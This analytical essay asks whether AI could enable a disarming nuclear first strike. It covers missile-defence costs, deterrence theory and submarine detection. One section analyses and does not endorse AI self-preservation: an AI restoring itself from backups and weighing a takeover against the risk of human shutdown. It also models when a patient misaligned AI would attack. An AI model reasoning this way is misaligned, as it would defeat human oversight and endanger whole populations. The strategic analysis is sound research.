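The accounts may also exaggerate how much AI could save in a large arms build-up. Both companies spread their research costs over a small number of launches. A state that built thousands of interceptors would spread its research costs over all of them, so research would already be a small part of the price of each.

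Component prices raise the same difficulty. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale attributes most of the gap to research and testing costs that manufacturers must recover from a small number of sales. Larger orders would therefore lower the price even without AI, and a rival government could place large orders too.

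Pimpale estimates that the price of a complete American ground-based interceptor could fall from $70 million to about $3 million. Part of that saving doesn't depend on AI, since Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could already build the interceptor for perhaps a quarter of the current price. AI would then account for the fall from about $17.5 million to $3 million, roughly sixfold. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which AI would hardly make cheaper. With the silo included, the price would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. Pimpale suggests avoiding the cost of silos by keeping many interceptors together in one battery.

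Testing and manufacturing would slow the build-up and add to its cost. Even if an AI designs a rocket motor quickly, someone still has to fire it on a test stand and wait for the results. Factories also depend on knowledge that experienced workers have never written down, which Pimpale considers the largest technical uncertainty in building hundreds of thousands of interceptors.

The evidence supports a severalfold fall in costs much better than a hundredfold one. Capable robots would change the estimate, because they could also do the physical work. Aschenbrenner assumes such robots and Pimpale does not, which explains much of the difference between their claims.

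### Catching what the strike misses

A first strike and a missile defence that are each inadequate alone might succeed together. Interceptors that could not stop an intact arsenal might be able to stop a few dozen warheads left after a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rates a disarming strike unlikely to work by itself, but says defences could plausibly "mop up" the surviving weapons. Pimpale agrees, and calls missile defence the part that makes the combination viable.

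According to the formula given earlier, an attacker without missile defences would have to eliminate 99.94 per cent of Russia's 1,596 ballistic-missile warheads for fewer than one to arrive on average. If the attacker had defences that stopped 98 per cent of the remaining warheads, its strike would have to eliminate only 97 per cent.

That would still be very hard to achieve. Three per cent of those warheads is about 48, and a single Russian submarine carries about 64, so the attacker could not let even one fully loaded submarine escape. The submarine's missiles would also launch from one place in quick succession, which would make them especially hard for interceptors in orbit to stop.

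Building a large missile defence would also make a surprise strike harder. A strike works best without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But nobody can hide tens of thousands of interceptors, and Pimpale thinks an effective system would take three to five years to build. A threatened government could use that time to send its launchers into the field and its submarines to sea. An AI-run state might keep its plans secret more easily than a human government could, since fewer people would have to know them, but its satellites would be just as visible.

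### Two cities or twenty

If an attacker could destroy at most 90 per cent of an arsenal, the assured-destruction school, which includes most academic strategists, would call that ability nearly worthless. The damage-limitation school, whose view has long guided American planning, would disagree.

Glaser and Fetter (2016), writing about American strategy towards China, are close to the assured-destruction school. They place the threshold for meaningful damage limitation between ten warheads on ten American cities and an attack that would kill about a fifth of the population. Ten warheads on the largest cities would end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of American output. They think the threat of far less damage would be enough to deter. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that leaders would see the loss of even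 one city as "a catastrophic blunder".

In *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange of letters about Glaser and Fetter's article, Matthew Kroenig rejects the idea of a threshold. He argues that any president would want to save as many people as possible, so every warhead destroyed has some value. Glaser and Fetter answer that the people saved might face famine and disease in a country that no longer functioned, and that building the forces to save them would be expensive and make war more likely.

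Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a damaged country with different alternatives. Suppose that *n* warheads arrive and do harm equal to

100 × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/50)).

The numbers are invented, but the curve flattens in the way McNamara's analysts found.

| Warheads that arrive | Harm |
|---|---|
| 400 | 100 |
| 40 | 55 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 |

Destroying 90 per cent of a 400-warhead arsenal reduces the harm from 100 to 55. A leader considering an attack in peacetime compares 55 with no harm at all, and will almost certainly decide against it. But if the leader is sure that the other side is about to launch everything, the comparison is between 55 and 100, and the leader may decide to strike first. Glaser and Fetter draw this distinction themselves, and warn that the second situation could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

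How many warheads the leader would accept in return also depends on what it hopes to gain. Even one is too many if the gain is worth 1 unit, but up to 14 would be acceptable if it is worth 25. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments and countries already at war to tolerate more losses than a democracy at peace. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author makes a similar point about AI: an actor that cares mainly about the distant future, can rebuild easily and accepts risk needs a much smaller technical lead before an attack looks worthwhile.

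Such an AI might attack with a plan that any American president would reject. It would be more likely to do so if it expected the outside states to attack it anyway, because holding back would then gain it nothing. To deter it, governments would have to convince it that they would leave it alone if it did not strike, and some might be unwilling to promise that.

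## The case that a misaligned AI would not be deterred by threats to people

Even unstoppable retaliation deters only a decision-maker who would mind the damage. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the economist Daniel Ellsberg treated deterrence and blackmail as the same activity, in which one side uses threats to influence another's choice. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Ellsberg mainly asked why anyone would believe the threat, since punishing usually harms the punisher too. With a misaligned AI, it is also uncertain whether the punishment would hurt the AI.

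Nuclear retaliation against cities mostly hurts people. A misaligned AI might value the people of its own country only as workers or as hostages. It would need the workers only until it had machines to replace them. Hostages would be useful because foreign governments might hesitate to kill millions of people who never chose to live under an AI. But once the missiles were launched, the hostages would have already failed to prevent retaliation, and the AI would lose little more when they died.

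### A decision rule

Suppose an AI is considering a disarming strike. Let *G* be what it would gain by removing its rivals' weapons, *r* the probability of retaliation, *L* the loss from retaliation as the AI itself values it, and *W* what it expects if it waits. It attacks if

*G* − *rL* > *W*,

so retaliation deters it only if *r* is greater than (*G* − *W*) / *L*. In the earlier model of a crisis, nuclear war cancelled the gain. Here the attacker keeps its gain even if some missiles get through.

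The loss consists of people and the means of operation, which are the computers, power stations, factories and other equipment that the decision-maker needs to keep going. All the numbers in the table below are invented, and the gain is always 20.

| Decision-maker | Loss of people | Loss of means | Value of waiting | Probability of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human government | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
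| AI that barely values people | 2 | 10 | 10 | 83% |
| The same AI, if it can restore itself from copies | 2 | 3 | 10 | Even certain retaliation is not enough |
| The same AI, if it expects shutdown | 2 | 10 | 0 | Even certain retaliation is not enough |
| The same AI, if it still needs human workers | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| The same AI, if it would do almost as well by waiting | 2 | 10 | 18 | 17% |

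A plan with an 80 per cent chance of preventing retaliation would be far too risky for the human government but good enough for the AI in the second row. The outside states' arsenals are the same in both cases. In the last two rows, the AI is nearly as easy to deter as the government, although it cares no more about people for their own sake than it did before.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the gain. If ruling the world were worth 200 instead of 20, even a decision-maker who valued people as much as the human government does would attack despite certain retaliation.

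### Restoring an AI from copies

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is mainly about human governments, and one reader replied that it overlooked how little an AI might lose. An AI can spread its computers over many places and restore any AIs lost in an attack from backups or surviving copies. The reader argued that an AI could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if it destroyed all of the enemy's, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild and then expand unopposed.

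An AI could easily keep backups of itself, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single drive. An AI that cares about some result in the world, and not about its own survival as such, should be satisfied with any copy that will pursue the same result.

Some AIs might be deterred by a threat to their data centres even if they had backups elsewhere. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) distinguishes a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the many instances of the model that can run at once. The instances might care about each other's resources as much as their own, or not at all. If they cared only about their own, a backup would do little for an instance about to lose its data centre, and an AI-run state would consist of many agents that each had something to lose.

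The reader's argument also depends on destroying the enemy completely. A disarming strike destroys weapons but leaves most of the rival's people and factories. An AI-run China that kept only 1 per cent of its industry after a war with the United States would also face Russia, India and others that still had their nuclear weapons and nearly all of their industry. For the war to be worthwhile, it would have to disarm all of them or be sure they would leave it alone while it rebuilt.

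In reply, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a misaligned AI would need a smaller lead than a human government to have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. A state that cares about its civilians needs a lead so large that it could win with almost no losses.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to get what it wants, from an overwhelming advantage, which also lets it do so with negligible losses. Delaney thinks that even an attack with advanced miniature drones would probably leave some of a rival's warheads usable, perhaps dozens. The attacker might then have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, which could be enough for an AI that did not value the cities at risk.

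Some of the costs of war that Delaney lists would matter even to an AI that cares about nobody. A war would divert resources, such as factories, from rapid economic growth and end profitable trade with the victim.

### Why human leaders held back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, were among those who wanted the United States to exploit it, and both advocated attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. Bostrom considered what might stop a human organisation from using such an advantage to take control of the world, and whether the same things would stop an AI.

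The first is that people get less and less from additional resources. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so someone who valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent between betting and not betting, and would take either bet if the odds improved slightly. An AI might value resources this way.

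People also don't always try to maximise anything. They may settle for an outcome that is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as their position seems to require. And they are unsure what their actions would lead to, since even successful revolutions often disappoint the people who made them. Bostrom thinks that an AI need not share these habits, and that a superintelligent one might foresee the consequences more clearly.

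Allies who seize power together may also turn on each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 might next push out the other 25, and so on. Each member therefore has some reason to defend the existing rules. A single unified AI would not have this problem, but it might be severe for an AI-run state made up of instances that cared only about themselves.

Finally, conquering the world in the 1940s would have been enormously expensive, politically damaging and deadly. A big enough technical lead would reduce the expense, the political damage and the deaths. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

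That last case assumes that second-strike forces no longer work, so it adds nothing to the argument about an AI that expects retaliation. The points about resources and decision-making are relevant because they would apply while the missiles still worked, but they show only that an AI could lack human restraint. Whether a particular AI would lack it depends on what its training produced.

### Would it gamble?

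An AI with Bostrom's first trait is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result of a gamble. Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse instead, so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before. Its suggested formula for the value of resources *w* is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*),

where a higher *α* means more caution.

The difference could be large for an AI that controlled the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. Suppose that a successful attack would give it the whole world, a failed attack would leave it with nothing, and waiting would let it keep what it has. A risk-neutral AI would value the whole world at four times its present holdings, and would attack once its chance of success passed 25 per cent. If the AI were cautious enough that *αw* equalled 2 at its present size, it would value the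 whole world at only about 16 per cent more than what it already had, and would attack only if its chance of success were at least 86 per cent. Again, the numbers are invented.

In Forethought's example, an even more cautious AI prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe. The proposal is meant to let companies pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Training would use small gambles, though, and the AI might behave differently with the world at stake. Forethought says that in early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to very high stakes.

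*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about existing models' attitudes to risk. Researchers offered each model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, then varied the sure payment to find where the model switched. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, which is clearly cautious. GPT-5.1 valued it at about 9.3 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, both neutral on the test's scale. Newer models were more likely to calculate the average payoff and choose by it, and some gave surprisingly little weight to legal or moral details in the scenarios.

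Anthropic's models were an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the others, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it very often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models do not have to become risk-neutral as they become more capable.

These results are weak evidence about nuclear war. All the gambles had even odds, whereas an AI planning an attack might face a small chance of an extreme loss. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts in the world. Payne's war games were closer to a decision about nuclear attack. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) reports that the models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though nothing real was at stake.

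Caution can also favour attack. A very cautious AI would mainly try to avoid losing everything, and foreign nuclear weapons might be the most likely cause of such a loss. Suppose it saw a 20 per cent chance that other states would eventually destroy it if it waited, and a 10 per cent chance that a disarming strike would fail and lead to its destruction. Attacking would then be the more cautious choice. Forethought's scheme has the same limit, because it works only if the AI thinks cooperation is more likely to benefit it than rebellion is to succeed. Forethought accepts that an AI nearly certain of winning would not meet this condition.

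### Shutdown and patience

An AI that expects humans to shut it down has less to lose by attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward per period. In each period, humans may shut it down permanently. The AI can accept that risk, or take a one-off loss to seize control and remove the risk.

If the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent per period and the chance of shutdown is also 1 per cent, waiting is worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units before subtracting losses from the fight, so it should fight if those losses would be below about 49. If both rates are 10 per cent, it should fight only if the losses would be below about 4. An AI that cares half as much about each period as about the one before would not fight even if fighting caused it no losses.

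Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, which favours attacking. If a failed attack left the AI with nothing, the AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to justify attacking in the first example, even if the fighting itself did not reduce its payoff. The AI also gains only safety from winning in this model. With no risk of shutdown, waiting would be worth 100 units and attacking at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to attack.

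An AI that has taken over its own government still faces danger from officials and soldiers who might turn on it, and from foreign countries. Outside states could therefore deter it better by promising to leave it alone than by threatening its population, but Saklakov's argument suggests that the promise would be hard to keep. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, humans who know this have good reason to try to shut it down first.

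Fear of a first strike makes this worse. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), each side can strike or wait, and Ellsberg asked how likely an enemy strike would have to seem before striking first became the better choice. If striking first is worth the same to a side whatever its enemy was about to do, that probability is

(peace − striking first) / (peace − suffering the first strike).

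In normal times, a 90 per cent chance of retaliation would deter both the government and the AI in the first two rows of the table. At those odds, striking first is worth −70 to the government and 9.2 to the AI, while peace is worth 10 to each. If the enemy struck first, the government would lose 100 and the AI 12. The government would therefore strike first only if it thought an enemy attack was more than 73 per cent likely, while the AI's threshold is about 4 per cent. A threat that only just deters an AI could therefore fail after a single false alarm.

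An AI might still delay an attack if the risk of being removed while it waits is low enough. Suppose it thinks that an attack now has a 60 per cent chance of success, and that after five more years of research the chance would be 95 per cent. If there is a 3 per cent risk each year that humans will remove it, its chance of surviving the five years and then winning is about 82 per cent, so it should wait. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, that chance falls to about 56 per cent, so it should attack now.

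A patient AI may therefore leave its neighbours alone for years while still considering an attack. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a similar objection to risk-averse AIs, arguing that the most powerful ones would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so no earlier failures would serve as a warning. The reply was that companies could get a warning by paying an AI for evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned. Foreign governments would have much less to offer an AI that already ran a great power.

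### An AI that still needs people

Existing militaries and economies need people to crew submarines, repair power lines and run chip factories. An AI that depended on these workers would have a practical reason to avoid retaliation, even if it didn't otherwise care about them. In the table, the probability of retaliation needed to deter the AI fell from 83 to 20 per cent when the value of people was raised from 2 to 40.

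That value would vary greatly from person to person. Losing a few thousand chip engineers might set the AI back by years, while losing a city of retired people might not set it back at all. The AI could also move the workers it needed most away from likely targets before attacking. Counting deaths, as McNamara's analysts did, would then be a poor guide to how much damage would deter it.

An AI's dependence on people might not last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) casts doubt on the hope that humans and AI will remain partners after AI has become far better than humans at every task, including the version of that hope in which humans have bargaining power because AI still needs things that only they supply. An AI might therefore be fairly easy to deter soon after taking over a country and become steadily harder to deter as it built robots.

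### Rulers who care little for their citizens

Human rulers have also been willing to sacrifice their people. In 1957, Mao Zedong told a meeting of Communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. Yet in 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union and hints of a Soviet nuclear attack, Mao and other Chinese leaders left Beijing for their own safety, and China agreed to talks.

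A ruler who cares little about ordinary citizens usually still cares about staying alive and in power. Suppose he values the people lost at only 20, his own life and regime at 60, and the means of operation at 10. The total loss is 90, so an 11 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter him, almost the same as for the human government in the table. American planners reasoned similarly. A directive President Carter signed in 1980 put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control, which Soviet leaders were thought to value most.

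A ruler who is indifferent to citizens may therefore still be deterrable. The AI in the third row of the table is harder to deter because it can also replace itself. The equivalent of threatening a dictator's life and regime would be threatening the AI's computers and power supply, if missiles could destroy enough of them.

Automation could make human rulers more like the AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that once machines run a country's industry, its leaders no longer need their civilians to stay strong. If the leaders are also personally safe, they can take greater risks with everyone else's lives to gain an advantage over other countries. It expresses less concern that they would start a nuclear war to win it than that they would seize resources or make reckless threats, and end up in an accidental war over something like a larger share of the Moon.

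## Whether AI could find missile submarines at sea

An AI that cared little for its cities might accept a few incoming warheads, but one missile submarine can carry dozens. An AI-run state would therefore have to find almost every missile submarine at sea to disarm its rivals. Several specialists who have examined the physics expect only gradual progress in detecting them over the next few decades. But they assume that research will continue at roughly its present pace, and an AI-run state might make it much faster.

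### From first contact to sinking

An attacker has to detect a possible submarine and then identify it. Navies mostly use passive sonar, which only listens. According to Finabel (2026), a cooperation body for European armies, passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. Active sonar, which sends out sound pulses and detects their echoes, is usually even worse at this. An attacker that followed the wrong submarine would leave a missile submarine free to retaliate.

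The attacker must also locate the submarine and keep track of it. At 5 knots, a submarine covers 222 km in 24 hours. A day after it was last detected, if its course is unknown, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square km, slightly larger than England and Wales. The area grows with the square of the time, so after a week it is about the size of Australia, unless a coast limits it. Analysts narrow the search area by simulating many possible paths and giving each a probability, which they revise whenever a new signal arrives.

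The last step, destroying the submarine, requires knowing its recent position. Pimpale puts the lethal range of a one-megaton nuclear depth charge at about 3.6 km. If a missile took half an hour to deliver the charge, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be up to 4.6 km from where the attacker last detected it, and about four charges would cover the area it could have reached. After a day without contact, the attacker would need at least 3,800 charges, more than the American nuclear stockpile.

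An attacker would have to succeed at all this against every submarine at about the same time. If it has a 95 per cent chance against each of ten submarines, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of getting all ten, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each.

The ten searches may not be independent. Suppose they all rely on one new sensor, which has a 95 per cent chance of working against the enemy's submarines. If it works, the attacker finds all ten, and if it doesn't, the attacker finds none. The attacker still finds 9.5 submarines on average, but its chance of finding them all rises from 60 to 95 per cent, and its chance of finding none rises from practically zero to 5 per cent. A shared sensor is therefore much more useful for a disarming strike than ten independent searches that each have the same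 chance of success.

An attacker could test its tracking method against satellite photographs of submarines returning to harbour. If it has tracked a submarine correctly, the track should end at the harbour when the submarine arrives. An AI that did this for several years would have good evidence about whether its method worked in peacetime, but weaker evidence about how well it would work against crews who had gone to sea expecting war.

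### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

The United States came close to solving the problem of finding missile submarines at sea during the Cold War. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet submareven-launched missiles had fairly short ranges, so submarines from the Soviet Union's western ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten America. The US Navy had laid a network of underwater microphones there, called SOSUS. It could detect submarines from far away because they were noisy and some layers of the deep ocean trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down.

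In the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in shallower seas near home, where the Soviet navy could protect them and sound did not carry as far. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. American attack submarines also followed missile submarines out of port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

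This is the best evidence that a whole fleet of missile submarines can be vulnerable while its government still relies on it. But the American success depended on an advantage in quietness that has since shrunk. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but at best a rough distance. A pursuer has to manoeuvre to locate the target, so it must be able to move faster than the target without being heard. American submarines could do this behind noisy Soviet ones. Russia's newest submarines are nearly as quiet as America's, and Stefanick thinks the old advantage is very unlikely to return.

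The United States also has fewer attack submarines to follow missile submarines. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In 2018, a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and would have to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

### How long a search would take

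If the attacker has not followed the submarines from port, it has to search for them. Stefanick works through an example that fits either Russia or China. Five missile submarines patrol an area of 3 million square km, each in its own region of 600,000 square km, and the United States knows the boundaries of these regions. It sends two attack submarines into each region. The attack submarines move at 10 km an hour and detect everything within 10 km, with no false alarms, and nobody interferes with them.

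The attack submarines could sweep the whole area once in 63 days. That would be enough if the targets stayed still, but a moving submarine may wander into water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of having found it after time *t* is then about

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the time needed to sweep the area once. Reaching 95 per cent takes about three times as long as one sweep, or roughly six months. Even then, the chance of having found all five submarines is only 77 per cent. After 60 days it is about 10 per cent.

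The same formula gives a rough idea of what an AI would have to change, since search time depends on area, detection range and the number of searchers.

| Change to the example | Time for a 95% chance against each submarine |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Detection range falls to 3 km | 21 months |
| Better software triples the detection range | 2 months |
| Stolen patrol plans shrink the search area tenfold | 19 days |
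| Detection range grows tenfold, and 200 craft search instead of 10 | 22 hours |
| The submarines use an area ten times larger | 5 years |

No single improvement makes the search fast enough for a surprise attack, but the effects of separate improvements multiply. An AI-run state that could both make sensors much better and build many more of them could search much faster than one that could do only one of these. Espionage might help as much as a better sensor, as tapping Soviet cables did.

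The example favors the attacker by leaving out false alarms and by assuming a long detection range. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, one of China's main routes into the Pacific. The study estimated that an American towed array would detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 km, and a large seabed array at 5 to 63 km. A fast submarine would be detectable up to 90 km away, but a crew trying to hide has no reason to go fast.

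### Sonar

Sound travels much further through water than light or radio waves do, so sonar is still the main way to find submarines. Its main limit is background noise, because once a submarine is quieter than the sea around it, better microphones pick up more of the noise along with more of the submarine's sound. British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic in 2009, and Stefanick cites such accidents as a sign of how hard nuclear submarines are to detect, even for other submarines.

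Background noise is also rising in the Barents Sea, where many Russian missile submarines patrol. It has recently increased by about 10 decibels a decade, or tenfold in power, as shipping has grown. In the deep part of the South China Sea, noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan Island, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming oceans are changing the way sound travels underwater. An AI could model these conditions better than navies do now, but it would need up-to-date measurements from the waters it was searching.

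Active sonar can find a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale gives a range of about 50 to 100 km for powerful low-frequency systems. But the sound weakens on its way to the submarine and again on its way back, so the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo. They can then turn away before the searcher finds them.

Navies can partly avoid this by separating the transmitter from the receivers. The submarine's crew hears the transmitter but doesn't know where the silent receivers are. Such networks work well in seas their owner controls, and Stefanick expects them to be among the most cost-effective sensors of the next 20 years. An attacker would find it much harder to install and maintain one in an enemy's home waters.

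### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum magnetometers use the behaviour of atoms or electrons to measure such distortions very precisely, and press reports often present them as a threat to submarines. Coy's MIT bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2025), shows that they may be less of a threat than those reports suggest, because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive would therefore have only slightly more than twice the range.

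The manufacturer of one current magnetic detector, which is already a quantum device, claims a range of 1,200 metres. Coy estimates that near-future sensors might reach about 10 km at most, if they could separate the submarine's signal from natural variations in the magnetic field. That is a big assumption, because in one test of an airborne detector, random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after correction. On Coy's figures, a submarine's signal would fall to that level within 3 km.

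Coy says full coverage would take about a million floating sensors, even if each had a range of 10 km. That figure seems to be for the world's entire ocean. Each sensor would cover about 314 square km, so a protected sea of 3 million square km would need roughly 10,000, which a rich state could afford. Keeping them working while the Russian or Chinese navy watched would be harder. In *Here and Not* (2023), a doctoral dissertation on quantum sensing and deterrence, Lindsay Rand also expects gradual improvement over the next ten years, not a revolution.

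Satellites could search far larger areas. Radar cannot detect a submerged submarine directly, but it might detect the disturbance its wake causes at the surface. Pimpale thinks that the United States or China could build a radar network with continuous coverage by 2030. Either country might disguise the network's purpose by adapting internet satellites, such as America's Starlink or China's Qianfan.

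It is less clear that the radar would have anything to detect. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. The United States and the Soviet Union put great effort into this method from the 1970s, but Stefanick finds no public evidence that it can reliably track submarines on patrol. More satellites would shorten the gaps between observations but would not make a faint wake stronger.

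Lasers can detect even a stationary submarine, because it still reflects light. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 metres and says China is working on a system that could reach 500. The main obstacle is cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time. An attacker could wait for clear weather, as Pimpale points out, but would need it over every submarine at once. If cloud hid each of ten widely separated submarines half the time, all ten would be visible together in only about one in a thousand observations. Neither lasers nor radar can detect submarines under sea ice, where Russian submarines often operate.

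### Underwater drones

Drones could follow submarines from port, which would avoid the need to search for them at sea. All missile submarines leave from a small number of known bases, and a state with highly automated factories could station many drones outside each. Steering a drone through currents, fishing nets and shallow water while following a faint sound has been a serious obstacle, but AI may well overcome it. Pimpale considers it highly plausible that a small drone could carry a good enough tracking system.

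Energy is a harder problem. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an advanced power source could travel about 2,780 km in 12 days at 9.3 km an hour, or 560 km in a little over a day at 19 km an hour. Missile submarines stay out for months. A diesel engine would give the drone more range but make it easy to hear. A small nuclear reactor would need the same quieting as a full-sized submarine's, and Stefanick thinks this would make the drone nearly as expensive as an attack submarine.

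Drones could also work in relays, each handing over to another when its battery ran low. Since nobody knows where a submarine will go, replacements would have to be waiting everywhere. Drones communicate underwater mainly by sound, and Stefanick assumes their signals would have a range of 10 km. Covering 10 million square km at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. An economy run by machines might be able to build that many, but signals with even a 10 km range would be loud enough for submarine crews to hear, and the crews would know they were being followed.

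The newest Chinese drones may weaken the argument about energy. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two designs about 40 metres long that China was testing in the South China Sea in late 2025. Their claimed range is 18,500 km, which would last about 80 days at 9.3 km an hour if they can achieve that range at that speed. Little public information exists about how quiet they are, and a noisy drone could not follow a submarine secretly.

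### What AI could add

Combining different sensors is the most promising use of AI in Pimpale's proposal because it could help distinguish real submarines from false contacts. Suppose a sensor network checks every square kilometre of a 3-million-square-km sea once an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 10,000 checks. It would produce 300 false contacts an hour, compared with perhaps five real submarines. Its operators could reduce the false contacts by making it less sensitive, but then it would miss more submarines.

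If a second kind of sensor has the same error rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, the two will wrongly agree only about once every 33 hours. But requiring them to agree also makes the real submarine harder to detect. If each sensor detects it in half of its checks, both will detect it in only a quarter. Better software could make more use of partial evidence than this rule does, for instance by looking for weak signals that line up along a plausible path.

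The benefit of combining sensors depends on their making different mistakes. A storm that hides wakes from radar also makes the sea louder, so radar and sonar may fail together. A decoy that sounds like a submarine and has a magnetic signature could fool two kinds of sensor at once. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a claimed range of 1,400 km.

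Software also has theoretical limits. Stefanick explains that when false contacts become too dense for a particular system, its tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Statistical theory also sets a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate a position from a given set of measurements. An AI might bring sonar processing much closer to that limit, but going beyond it would require better data.

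In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies most often cited as threats to submarines. Sanchez found that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, improved detection, and that the gains were gradual. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection today. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

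These conclusions are more reliable about physics than about AI. Sanchez judged the sonar algorithms by results in the unclassified literature, and navies may already have better ones. AI that does much of its own research could also improve them faster than the past record suggests. The effect would depend on how far present methods fall short of the theoretical limit, which outsiders do not know. In the example above, the search would still take two months if the range of sonar tripled.

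Stefanick goes further than Sanchez and argues that new technology will help protect submarines more than it helps find them. A navy can install sensors, drones and mines near its own coast more cheaply than an enemy can operate them there. It can also collect years of recordings from those waters to train its AI. On this view, submarines should remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

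The argument assumes that China, Russia, and the United States and its allies will improve at about the same rate. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about evenly matched rivals but replies that AI could put one side many years ahead. A state with such a lead might build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, faster than its rivals could redesign their submarines.

This objection is fair, and it is the main reason not to apply the 20-year forecast to an AI-run state. But two to four years is an estimate of how long the system would take to build. It assumes that combining several methods will reliably track a slow, deep submarine, which none of them has yet done. Even if an AI made the satellites cheaper and the software better, the signals could still be too weak.

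### Protected seas and the open ocean

American missile submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific, mostly alone. They can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and they rely on staying hidden. Russia and China keep most of theirs in seas near home, often called bastions, where aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can defend them against anyone who comes looking. Each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres.

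A hunter in a bastion is also being hunted. If the defenders find intruders at a rate *a*, and an intruder finds missile submarines at a rate *b*, the chance that the defenders succeed first is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is three times *b*, the defenders find the intruder first three times out of four. The chance that five intruders would each find their submarine first is about one in a thousand. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic that American analysts called "delousing". An AI might accept losing drones this way, but the defenders would learn from each loss that somebody was hunting their submarines.

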